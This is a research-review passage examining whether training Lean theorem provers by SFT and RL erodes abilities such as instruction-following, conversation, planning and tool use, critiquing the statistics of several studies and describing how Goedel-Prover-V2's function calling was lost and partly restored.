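Some developers train provers to reason in words. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that RL had improved earlier provers so little because those models lacked habits such as checking their own work and abandoning a failed approach. They collected failed and successful proofs of the same theorems, had Claude write reflections that might lead from the failed proof to the successful one, and trained the provers on these examples before RL. The RL reward then depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, so reflection was not rewarded for its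 own sake. Counting how often a prover checks its work before and after RL would show directly whether this kind of reward weakens a skill it doesn't target.

### Advice in ordinary language

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether advice in words helps a model write a Lean proof. For each problem, they added the correct multiple-choice answer to the prompt as a hint. One problem asks for the expected time at which a random walk first reaches either of two limits, and its hint was the optional stopping theorem, a standard result about random processes.

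The hints raised the scores of two general models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but substantially lowered those of Goedel-Prover-SFT and Goedel-Prover-DPO. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary-language guidance can interfere with the formal patterns provers have learned.

The experiment can't exclude a simpler explanation. Provers learn from prompts with a nearly fixed format, so any extra text might hurt their performance, whether or not it contains useful mathematics. An evaluator could test this by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the hint, then giving the hint's advice as the name of a Lean theorem. If the irrelevant sentence lowered scores as much as the hint did, the problem would be the unfamiliar prompt rather than the advice.

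The two Goedel-Provers also proved only 34 and 36 theorems without hints, so losing ten would look like a dramatic decline. The paper's tables show DeepSeek-R1 proving 10.9% of the theorems in the main results but 14.4% in the breakdown by field. An effect of a few points for that model would be hard to trust. Yuan and colleagues did not give hints to the provers' starting model, so we don't know whether training on proofs caused the difficulty.

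Other evidence is mixed on whether provers use the information in their prompts. When Liang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lemmas that it could use to prove a theorem, it often ignored them and started from scratch. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the lemmas much better, but Liang and colleagues give no counts for this observation.

*TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his analysis textbook, which builds many concepts from scratch instead of taking them from Mathlib. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 74 of the exercises when the prompt included the textbook's definitions and 46 when it did not. Kimina-Prover-8B solved 33 with the definitions and 30 without. So at least one prover can use unfamiliar material in a prompt when the material is in Lean and the theorem depends on it.

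Unfamiliar definitions hurt provers more than general models. When Taylor and colleagues rewrote the same exercises with Mathlib's definitions, the provers solved 26 percentage points more of them on average, while three general models solved about 17 points more. The comparison is inexact because the provers had 128 attempts per exercise and the general models had 8. The test is also one of formal proof, so it is only weak evidence about conversation or planning, but it does suggest that a prover's skill can be narrow even within its own specialty.

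### Writing a definition before a proof

Problems in applied mathematics often require finding a solution, not just proving that one exists. Suppose the task is to minimize ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, where A is a symmetric positive-definite matrix. The answer is x = A⁻¹b, but a model could prove that a minimum exists without finding it. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving the model a Lean file with two gaps to fill, the first with a definition of the answer and the second with a proof that the answer is correct.

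The AMBER benchmark has 200 problems. Of these, 118 require only a proof, and 82 also require constructing something, such as a formula or an algorithm. The table gives results at pass@16, and an attempt succeeds only if it fills every gap correctly.

| Model | Type | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | general | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | general | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | general | 9 |
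| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | specialized | 8 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | specialized | 8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that provers have lost some of their ability to follow instructions. They say provers often skip the definition and try to solve everything as a proof, which they call "tactical overfitting".

The scores are too close to support that conclusion. The best general models solved four more problems than the provers, and GPT-5.1 solved only one more. Chance would often produce gaps of that size. No model solved any of the 100 hard problems. The main results divide the problems by field and difficulty, not by whether the model had to write a definition, so they don't show that the provers did worse on problems that required one.

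The two examples that Yang and colleagues use to explain the provers' failures are not very convincing either. In both, Kimina-Prover tried to write the definition but made mistakes. In one, it had to derive the dual of an optimization problem (a related problem whose solution gives a bound on the original) and wrote the wrong formula. That is an error in mathematics or Lean, which following instructions better would not have fixed.

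Yang and colleagues could still be right, because it is quite plausible that a prover would treat every request as a theorem. An evaluator could measure this by counting the replies that leave out the definition, those that contain one Lean accepts, and those that contain a correct one. Comparing these counts with those for each prover's starting model would show whether training on proofs had made the problem worse.

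### Which abilities have results

The table collects the results so far for five provers, with all sizes of a prover grouped together. "Loss" means the prover did worse than its starting model or an earlier stage of its own training. A dash means no study discussed so far reports a result. The tool-use result comes from Chung and colleagues.

| Ability | Kimina-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Goedel-Prover | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
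|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mathematics | small loss | no clear change | – | very low score | – |
| Choosing a useful theorem | – | large loss | – | close to guessing | – |
| Using advice in words | – | – | – | advice lowered scores | – |
| Writing a definition before a proof | low score | – | – | – | low score |
| Using tools | – | – | – | – | nearly total loss |
| Following instructions outside Lean | – | – | – | – | – |
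| Conversation | – | – | – | – | – |
| Planning | – | – | – | – | – |
| Persuasion | – | – | – | – | – |
| Self-knowledge | – | – | – | – | – |

Only 9 of the 50 cells have a result, and only 4 of those compare the prover with an earlier version of itself. The abilities that matter most for safety have no results.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 would be a good prover to start with, because Yuan and colleagues could test it before SFT, after SFT and after RL. Giving all three versions the same tests of instruction-following and planning would show which stage of training, if any, weakened those abilities. The model is old, though, and newer provers such as Goedel-Prover-V2 write long passages of ordinary-language reasoning before each proof, which might preserve abilities that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 lost.

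## What training on ordinary mathematics does to other abilities

The closest controlled evidence on conversation, planning and instruction-following comes from general models trained on ordinary mathematics. The problems are written in words, and the RL reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known one. None of the training involved Lean, so the results apply to provers only by analogy.

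### One experiment, run twice

In the best-known experiment, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after supervised fine-tuning on solutions with long reasoning, but was 70.0 after reinforcement learning.

Cheng and colleagues later trained the same base model on the same collection of about 48,000 problems. Their RL run had 200 steps, and in each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. Their SFT run used about 40,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. The table compares the 2025 scores (Huan) with the 2026 scores (Cheng). The SFT models are the ones that reason at length before answering.

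| Benchmark | Base, 2025 | SFT, 2025 | RL, 2025 | Base, 2026 | SFT, 2026 | RL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting fabrications) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
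| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

Both SFT runs sharply lowered IFEval, CoQA and HaluEval scores but raised GPQA and ACPBench scores. The claim that RL preserves general abilities held up less well, because RL in the second study lowered IFEval by 6.6 points and HaluEval by 6.7. The standard error on IFEval is about 2 points, so that drop is probably real. The second RL run also learned less mathematics than the first, scoring 33.1 on AIME 2024 compared with 55.7, so a simple tradeoff between mathematics and instruction-following doesn't explain why it lost more of the latter.

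In the ACPBench row, the two studies report planning scores of 10.7 and 54.3 for the same base model. That gap must come from how the questions were asked or the answers scored. The two RL models finished within a point of each other, so RL appears to have added 55 points in one study and 12 in the other. The smaller gain is more believable, because 10.7 is far below what guessing would give.

Huan and colleagues' 2025 paper also misstates the RL model's average on the four reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics. The printed figure is 60.0, but the scores (57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2) average 51.0. The model's lead over the SFT version with long reasoning is therefore 5.7 points, not the 14.7 points implied by the printed averages.

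### Why some scores fell to zero

In HaluEval, a model judges whether a given answer contains made-up information. It replies "Yes" or "No", so random guessing would get about half the questions right. The SFT models scored 2.3 and 0.0, which is too low to be explained by ignorance. They probably gave answers that the scoring program could not read.

On two other benchmarks in the 2026 study, HeadQA and MC-TACO, Cheng and colleagues scored the model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, so the form of a reply could not affect the score. After SFT, the Qwen model's score rose from 36.1 to 36.4 on HeadQA and from 50.0 to 66.7 on MC-TACO. Two benchmarks are not many, but the results suggest that much of what looks like lost knowledge after SFT is a change in how the model replies.

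Length limits may have added to the problem. The 2026 study capped replies at 4,096 tokens on some tests, including a science test on which the Qwen SFT model's score fell from 42.2 to 0.0. A model that has learned to reason at length can easily reach that limit before it answers.

The IFEval loss is harder to explain away, because the test measures the form of the reply. Long reasoning can break a word limit or use a banned comma, and the Qwen team's assistant scored less than half as high with long reasoning as without it. But the SFT model trained on solutions without long reasoning scored only 41.4, so something besides the length of the reasoning must have lowered its score.

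Huan and colleagues also measured how much training changed the models' internal activity. They ran the same questions through each model before and after training, used principal component analysis to reduce each layer's activity to two numbers, and measured how far the average point had moved. RL moved it least. On the mathematics tests, the distance was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT with long reasoning. A comparison of word probabilities gave a similar result. RL mainly changed logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas SFT also changed many words unrelated to the problem.

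But these measurements don't explain the losses in conversation and instruction-following. On those tests, the distance was almost the same for RL (36.9) and SFT with long reasoning (38.2), even though one model kept its scores and the other lost most of them. SFT without long reasoning moved three times as far (113.7) but scored better than the other SFT version on CoQA and MC-TACO. An evaluator could not use this distance to predict which abilities a prover had lost.

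### Released models usually lose less

Harmon and colleagues took a broader, less controlled approach. They compared almost 30 already released models with the models each was derived from, and usually found low to moderate forgetting. Base models trained to reason gained a lot in mathematics and logic and lost little elsewhere, except in knowledge of culture. Larger models tended to forget less.

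They also pooled the results for SFT and RL because the two looked similar in their data, which is hard to reconcile with the large gap in the controlled experiment. Differences between the tests may explain part of the discrepancy. Their tests were mostly multiple-choice, and they gave base models examples of the right format, while the worst SFT losses in the controlled experiments came on tests that require a reply in a particular form.

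The main exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which lost heavily in logic and science. Its developers had used RL, so RL alone does not prevent such losses. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it failed mostly because it did not follow the prompt, and that it sometimes produced random text in several languages. Its scores therefore overstate how much knowledge it lost, though they fairly reflect how poorly it would serve someone using it this way. The small Kimina-Prover was built from this model, so it may follow instructions poorly even if it shows no further loss relative to this model.

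The breadth of the training data also seemed to matter. The OpenThinker models, trained on a mixture of subjects, showed low to moderate forgetting and some gains. OpenCodeReasoner, trained on a narrower set of programming examples, showed high forgetting and few gains. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of that forgetting to weaker instruction-following. They caution that no single factor explains their results for models trained on large amounts of reasoning data.

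### The same training, a different starting model

Cheng and colleagues also trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, by RL on the same mathematics problems in the same way. Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, although a few of the changes were less than a point. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Benchmark | Qwen before → after RL | Gemma before → after RL |
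|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusals) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Gemma-3-12B-IT had been trained as an assistant, while Qwen3-14B-Base had not, so Gemma could already answer in the expected form and had less room to improve at that. This could explain some of the cases where the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, such as MC-TACO and ACPBench. It doesn't explain why Gemma got better at calling tools while Qwen got worse.

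One example shows how Qwen got worse. Given a prompt for five facts about axolotls, the base model wrote one correct tool call and stopped. After RL, the model wrote the same call, then requested the tool's output, invented more of the exchange and repeated the call. The marking program counted this as a failure. The model could still choose the right tool and call it correctly, but it no longer stopped after the call.

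RL also seems to have made Qwen less safe. Its scores on two safety tests fell, by 7.7 points on WildGuardTest and 8.4 on WildJailbreak, though nothing in the training concerned harmful requests. A change like this could inflate a prover's score on a persuasion test.

### BoxNet and what many attempts can show

Planning is the ability that most clearly improved. On BoxNet, the puzzle about moving coloured boxes, mathematics RL raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The test has 100 problems, so the model solved 17 more of them at least once in 1,024 attempts. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the training, pass@1024 reached 67%.

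Gemma's results show why pass@1 alone can mislead. After training, its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, while its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. It gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the 16 problems it could already solve, but 1,011 correct answers on 14 problems it had never solved, including 749 in 1,024 attempts on one of them. The researchers also compared one answer from each model. Both were in the right format, but the base model's plan delivered only one of the three boxes and the trained model's plan delivered all three, so in this case the planning itself had improved.

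After narrow training on mathematics, both models solved more problems on this planning test. For safety, a gain like this deserves as much attention as a loss, because someone might assume that such training leaves planning unchanged or weakens it.

Several of the other results show the opposite pattern, in which training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@1024, but some of the evidence for it is weak. On AIME 2024, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, while its pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. That fall amounts to two of the 30 problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, pass@1024 fell from 100% to 97.5%, but random guessing would have about a 99% chance of getting any given question right within 16 attempts. The base model's perfect score therefore reflects the variety of its answers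 and is little evidence of its knowledge of science.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

The same training helps with some tasks and hurts others. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because RL mostly changes which problem-solving method a model tries.

They first looked for this in the models' answers. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 mathematics, science and programming questions from Qwen before RL and another 16 after, and had GPT-5.6-Luna group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given number of positions apart in a list. The base model used three methods across its 16 answers, while the model after RL used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list) every time.

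In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. RL did not necessarily teach it these methods, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

Their mathematical model splits each answer into two steps. Given a question x, the model chooses a strategy z from a fixed list, and then produces an answer y using that strategy:

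π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability of choosing strategy z for question x, and M(x) is the set of valid strategies, those that can lead to a correct answer. The probability of success is the sum, over the strategies in M(x), of the probability of choosing each one times the probability of carrying it out correctly.

RL rewards valid strategies on the training questions x₁, …, xₙ. To find out what happens on a new question x′, we need to know how similar the model finds it to each training question. The theory represents every question as a list of numbers φ(x), and measures similarity by the overlap

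c(x′, xᵢ) = ⟨φ(x′), φ(xᵢ)⟩ / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

where the top is the usual product of two vectors and the bottom is the squared length of φ(xᵢ). A strategy's support on x′ is the sum of the overlaps with every training question for which that strategy is valid:

support(z) = Σ c(x′, xᵢ), over all i for which z is in M(xᵢ)

Write S(x′) for the strategies with the most support. The transfer theorem describes the end of training with a very small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. At that point the model uses only the strategies in S(x′) on the new question, and it keeps their original proportions:

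π_RL(z | x′) = π₀(z | x′) / π₀(S(x′) | x′) if z is in S(x′), and 0 otherwise

where π₀ is the starting model. The probability of choosing a valid strategy is therefore

π₀(S(x′) ∩ M(x′) | x′) / π₀(S(x′) | x′)

If no strategy in S(x′) is valid for the new question, this is zero, and the model has forgotten how to answer it.

### An example with three strategies

Suppose a model can calculate, split a problem into cases, or check a claim against a passage. It trains on two mathematics problems, and only the first two strategies work on them. A new question asks whether a claim agrees with a passage, so only checking is valid. The new question's overlaps with the two training problems are 0.5 and 0.3.

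Calculating and splitting into cases each have support of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and checking has none, so S(x′) contains the first two strategies. If the starting model chose them 20% and 30% of the time on this question, the trained model chooses them 0.2/0.5 = 40% and 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time.

The theorem also gives the probabilities at any moment t during training:

π_t(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × Π [π_t(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

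Each training question multiplies a strategy's original probability by the factor by which that strategy's probability changed on the training question, raised to the power of the overlap. Suppose the model started with the same 20%, 30% and 50% on both training questions, and training has so far moved these to 36%, 54% and 10%. The probabilities of the first two strategies have grown by a factor of 1.8, and 1.8 to the power 0.8 is 1.60. The third has changed by a factor of 0.2, and 0.2 to the power 0.8 is 0.28. Multiplying the original probabilities by these results and rescaling them to total 1 gives the middle column.

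| Strategy on the new question | Before training | Partway | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate | 20% | 34% | 40% |
| Split into cases | 30% | 51% | 60% |
| Check the passage | 50% | 15% | 0% |

If the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly, its score on this question falls from 50% to 15% and then to zero. On another question with the same numbers, where splitting into cases is the valid strategy, its score rises from 30% to 60%, so one training run produces both forgetting and transfer.

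The middle column matters most in practice because real training stops before the limit. A model that checks the passage in 15% of attempts would still check it at least once in 16 attempts about 92% of the time, so it has kept the ability but uses it less often.

In this theory, SFT strengthens only the strategies in the example solutions, while RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. If both example solutions used calculation, SFT would lead the model to always calculate, and it would then fail the question that needs case analysis, on which RL had doubled its score. This fits the wider losses after SFT. It also fits the results for Gemma, which declined on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics after being trained to copy a Qwen model's solutions, while Qwen declined on only ten.

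A programming problem comes closest to showing this kind of forgetting in a real model. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of the successful programs sorted the numbers first, which is much faster than comparing every pair. After RL on mathematics and programming, all 1,024 of the model's programs ran out of time. The reward for programming problems was the share of ten tests that a program passed, so a slow program could still have earned some reward by handling the small cases. That may have encouraged slow methods, though this is a guess.

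Nobody has measured the overlaps for a real model, so the theory can explain a gain or a loss on any benchmark after the fact but cannot yet predict which will happen. It also assumes that the numbers representing each question stay fixed during training, which is not true of a real network. The count of methods covered only mathematics, science and programming, so there is no direct evidence that a change of strategy caused the losses on IFEval or ToolUse.

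### Whether SFT itself is the problem

In the 2026 conference version of their study, Huan and colleagues attribute the good transfer to training on the model's own outputs rather than to RL itself. On this view, the harm to other abilities comes from training a model to copy another model's solutions.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested this along with a second possible cause, the amount of data. In the usual comparison, SFT trains on one correct solution per problem, while RL trains on many attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They then trained other copies by SFT on answers from either the stronger Qwen3-14B or the finished RL model. The table gives the average score on twelve tests outside mathematics, including science, planning and common sense.

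| Training | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 attempts | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% RL model's and 10% Qwen3-14B's answers | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

The source of the answers made a 7-point difference when each source supplied about 138,000 examples. Adding data helped much more when it came from the RL model. Training for longer on fewer examples did not make up for the smaller dataset, so the variety of examples seems to matter more than the amount of computation.

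Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize better than RL, but their evidence supports only a tie. The best of several SFT mixtures averaged 44.4 and RL averaged 43.8. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the gap could easily be luck, and they did not repeat the training with different random seeds. In a second experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

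The comparison also gives SFT an unusual advantage, because the best SFT data came from a model that had already been through RL. SFT was therefore partly copying what RL had found, and someone who wanted to avoid RL could not use this recipe. The comparison does show that learning from examples need not damage other abilities if the examples are close enough to what the model would write itself.

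Some of RL's original lead also comes from two tests on which the SFT models probably gave unreadable answers. MMLU-Pro offers ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, but the SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, and 0.8% on the related MMLU-Pro+. Without these two tests, RL's lead over that model shrinks from 8.8 points to 3.0. Its lead over the SFT model trained on one of the RL model's answers per problem shrinks from 5.0 to 1.6.

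Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they contain more rare methods. They had a language model label 138 solution methods in the training answers, and found that more of the rare ones appeared as the number of answers per problem grew. When they removed answers that used the rarest methods, the trained model used such methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, down from 108. This fits the strategy-selection theory that SFT preserves what its examples contain. But none of the twelve tests measures conversation or instruction-following, where SFT did the most harm in the earlier experiments, so the tie with RL may not extend to those abilities.

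### What to expect from a prover

Most provers go through heavy SFT and then RL. If they behave like the models in these experiments, they are more likely to lose other abilities during SFT, especially when the examples come from another model. Goedel-Prover-V2 trained on about 45 times as many examples as the 2026 SFT run, and the first ones came from another prover. Later examples came from its own successful attempts, so they may have done less harm. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's loss on multiple-choice questions came during SFT, which is consistent with this.

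The RL that follows probably doesn't repair the damage, because a reward for Lean proofs doesn't directly reinforce strategies for other tasks. Averaging a prover with its starting model, as Lin and colleagues did, isn't a dependable remedy either. When Harmon and colleagues averaged three trained models with their base models, even a small share of the base model made two of them worse. The third improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting.

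These predictions are weak, mainly because a Lean proof is so unlike ordinary conversation. This difference could make the losses worse, since the examples would contain no strategies that are useful in conversation. It could also make the losses smaller, since in the strategy-selection theory a question that has no overlap with any training question keeps its original probabilities. Training on Lean might then not affect conversation. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Provers that reason in words before each proof are closer to the models in these experiments.

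The controlled experiments applied SFT and RL to separate copies of a model, so they don't measure what RL does to a model that has already been through heavy SFT. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and larger provers may forget less. Qwen and Gemma gave opposite results, so a finding about one prover may not hold for another with a different starting model. None of the tests covered persuasion or self-knowledge.

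The best-supported forecast is that a prover will score lower than its starting model on IFEval when given the prompt alone, and that adding worked examples will recover part of the loss. The evidence does not settle whether planning ability will improve or decline.

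## How Goedel-Prover-V2 lost and regained tool use

Tool use is the only non-mathematical ability researchers have measured in a specialized prover before its training, after its training, and after an attempt to restore the ability. In the study, published in April 2026, Chung and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, one from the end of SFT and the finished model, which had also been through RL.

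### The function-calling test

A language model uses a tool by writing a function's name and arguments in a fixed notation, and other software runs the function. Chung and colleagues tested this ability with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). As Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the scoring program breaks each call down into a syntax tree, a structured list of its parts, so that it can check the function's name, the required arguments and their types.

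Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, a study of small models for function calling, illustrate the main categories with simple arithmetic.

| Category | Request | Functions on offer | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | What is 1 + 2? | add | add(1, 2) |
| Multiple | What is 1 + 2? | add, multiply | add(1, 2) |
| Parallel | What are 1 + 2 and 3 + 4? | add | add(1, 2) and add(3, 4) |
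| Parallel multiple | What are 1 + 2 and 3 × 4? | add, multiply | add(1, 2) and multiply(3, 4) |
| Irrelevance | What is 1 + 2? | multiply | no call |

Experts wrote BFCL's "non-live" items, and users contributed the "live" ones. BFCL also has multi-turn tasks, which need a series of calls over a conversation, and memory tasks, in which the model has to store and look up information.

The "overall" accuracy that Chung and colleagues report is the average of the live and non-live scores on the first four categories. It leaves out irrelevance, multi-turn tasks and memory. According to *bfcl_v4*, a documentation page for the evaluation program EvalScope, the official formula gives 10% of the weight each to live calls, non-live calls and avoiding calls when no tool fits, 30% to multi-turn tasks, and 40% to agentic tasks such as memory and web search. The study's overall figure therefore covers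 categories that make up only a fifth of the official score.

### What the prover lost

Qwen3-32B had an overall accuracy of 85.66%, while the prover scored 5.35% after SFT and 18.43% after RL. The fall "from 89.4% to nearly 0%" in the study's abstract is for the SFT version on the non-live items. After RL, the prover got 46.5% of the simple Python calls right, but only 3.5% of the items that required several calls to different functions. Both versions of the prover scored zero or close to it on every multi-turn and memory task.

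Tool use partly returned after RL, which is odd because the RL rewarded only Lean proofs. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues averaged the prover with its starting model again after RL, so the finished version may contain more of Qwen3-32B. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Chung and colleagues tested whether blending the weights could restore tool use. They combined the SFT version with Qwen3-32B in steps of 10%, from all prover to all Qwen. They used SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. A problem counted as showing tool use if at least one sampled answer contained a valid call that the software ran. As Qwen's share grew, tool use returned but the proof scores on miniF2F and ProofNet fell, and no blend kept both abilities.

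### Joining one model's searches to another's proofs

The researchers next tried training the prover further on examples of tool use, which they call traces. No available model could write good traces alone. Qwen3-32B could call tools, but only about 0.4% of its Lean proofs compiled. The prover wrote good proofs but did not call tools.

The researchers started from roughly 250,000 mathematics problems already translated into Lean. Qwen3-32B worked on these with a single tool, LeanSearch, which takes a description in words and returns matching theorems from Mathlib. They kept its reasoning and searches, discarded its final proof, and had the prover write a new one from the same search results. Of the new proofs, 21% compiled. The researchers kept only the roughly 18,000 traces in which the proof compiled and used at least one theorem the search had found.

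One trace concerns a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never have a common factor. The search returned a theorem that x and y have no common factor if some multiple of y is exactly one more than some multiple of x. The proof then needed only the identity

3(14n + 3) = 2(21n + 4) + 1

which holds because both sides equal 42n + 9.

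The researchers also selected smaller sets of 1,000 and 100 traces. They removed traces with trivial searches, favoured those with varied queries and more of the retrieved theorems in the final proof, and spread the selection across areas of Mathlib.

### What 100 traces restored

Chung and colleagues trained both versions of the prover on each set, going through the 100 traces 128 times, the 1,000 traces 32 times and the 18,000 traces once. Each update used 256 examples, so training on the smallest set took only about 50 updates. The table gives the results as percentages. Its multi-turn and memory columns are plain averages of the study's four multi-turn scores and three memory scores.

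| Model | Overall (single-turn) | Multi-turn | Memory | No tool fits (non-live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.66 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 80.00 |
| Prover after SFT | 5.35 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.83 |
| + 100 traces | 78.37 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 21.67 |
| + 1,000 traces | 78.21 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 36.25 |
| + 18,000 traces | 75.27 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 49.17 |
| Prover after RL | 18.43 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 91.25 |
| + 100 traces | 77.51 | 12.1 | 0.6 | 21.67 |
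| + 1,000 traces | 80.31 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 33.75 |
| + 18,000 traces | 78.76 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 34.58 |

The SFT version trained on 100 traces regained about 91% of Qwen3-32B's single-turn accuracy. LeanSearch was the only tool in those traces, so they included no choice between tools and none of BFCL's weather services, databases or file systems. Yet the prover's score on items that offered several functions rose from 9.0% to 92.5%.

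The training restored most of the original ability to make one correct tool call at a time, but little of the ability to carry out long tasks. The same model regained less than a fifth of Qwen3-32B's multi-turn average and about an eighth of its memory average. After 18,000 traces, it did even worse on multi-turn tasks.

### What search did for the proofs

The table shows how many theorems each model proved at pass@32. Qwen3-32B and the retrained provers used LeanSearch, while the original provers did not call it.

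| Model | ProofNet (of 186) | miniF2F (of 244) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25 | 35 |
| Prover after SFT | 40 | 205 |
| + 100 traces | 48 | 200 |
| + 1,000 traces | 52 | 202 |
| + 18,000 traces | 52 | 208 |
| Prover after RL | 42 | 214 |
| + 100 traces | 50 | 203 |
| + 1,000 traces | 50 | 206 |
| + 18,000 traces | 50 | 205 |

All six retrained models proved more theorems on ProofNet. The gains are small, but there is good evidence that search caused them. After training on 100 traces, the SFT version produced 48 successful proofs, 45 of which used a theorem that the search had returned. In 36 of those 45, at least one such theorem had never appeared in anything the SFT version wrote for ProofNet without the tool. In one exercise, for example, the model had to prove that the nonzero elements of a finite field multiply to −1. It searched for "product of nonzero elements of finite field", found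 the theorem in Mathlib and applied it.

This came with a loss on miniF2F, where the finished prover proved 8 to 11 fewer theorems. Chung and colleagues call the changes there mild, which is fair for the SFT version. But the finished prover was the strongest model on that test, and all three training sets made it worse. One likely reason is that competition problems depend less on finding the right theorem in a library, so searching helps little.

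### Why the damaged prover did best when no tool fitted

The last column of the BFCL results seems to show that training on proofs improved the model's judgement. When no tool fitted the request, the SFT version was right 95.83% of the time, compared with 80.00% for Qwen3-32B. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 80.2% for leading models, so the prover appears to beat them too.

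The score is high because the prover hardly ever called a tool. A reply in this category counts as correct if it contains no call, and the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model tested on BFCL, notes that the model need not explain why it made none. A program that answered every prompt with a blank line would score 100% in this category. Under the official formula, the damaged prover would earn about 9.5 of the 10 points for avoiding unsuitable calls but only about one of the 20 for correct single-turn calls.

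Calls that the scoring program can't read have the same effect. Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026), in *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B*, tested a small general model on requests in Tajik. The model appeared to decline correctly on 89.7% of the items where no tool fitted when a strict program recognized only its standard notation. A program that also accepted other notations gave 31.0%, because it caught calls to unsuitable tools that the strict program had missed.

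To avoid the trap, an evaluator can subtract how often a model calls a tool when none fits from how often it calls one when one does:

d = (calls when a tool fits) − (calls when no tool fits)

A model that never calls a tool or always calls one scores zero. The live part of BFCL has the data for both shares, because it includes a "relevance" category in which at least one function is suitable.

| Model | Calls when a tool fits | Calls when no tool fits | d |
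|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.8% | 26.6% | 67 |
| Prover after SFT | 6.3% | 4.9% | 1 |
| + 100 traces | 100.0% | 79.8% | 20 |
| + 1,000 traces | 93.8% | 66.5% | 27 |
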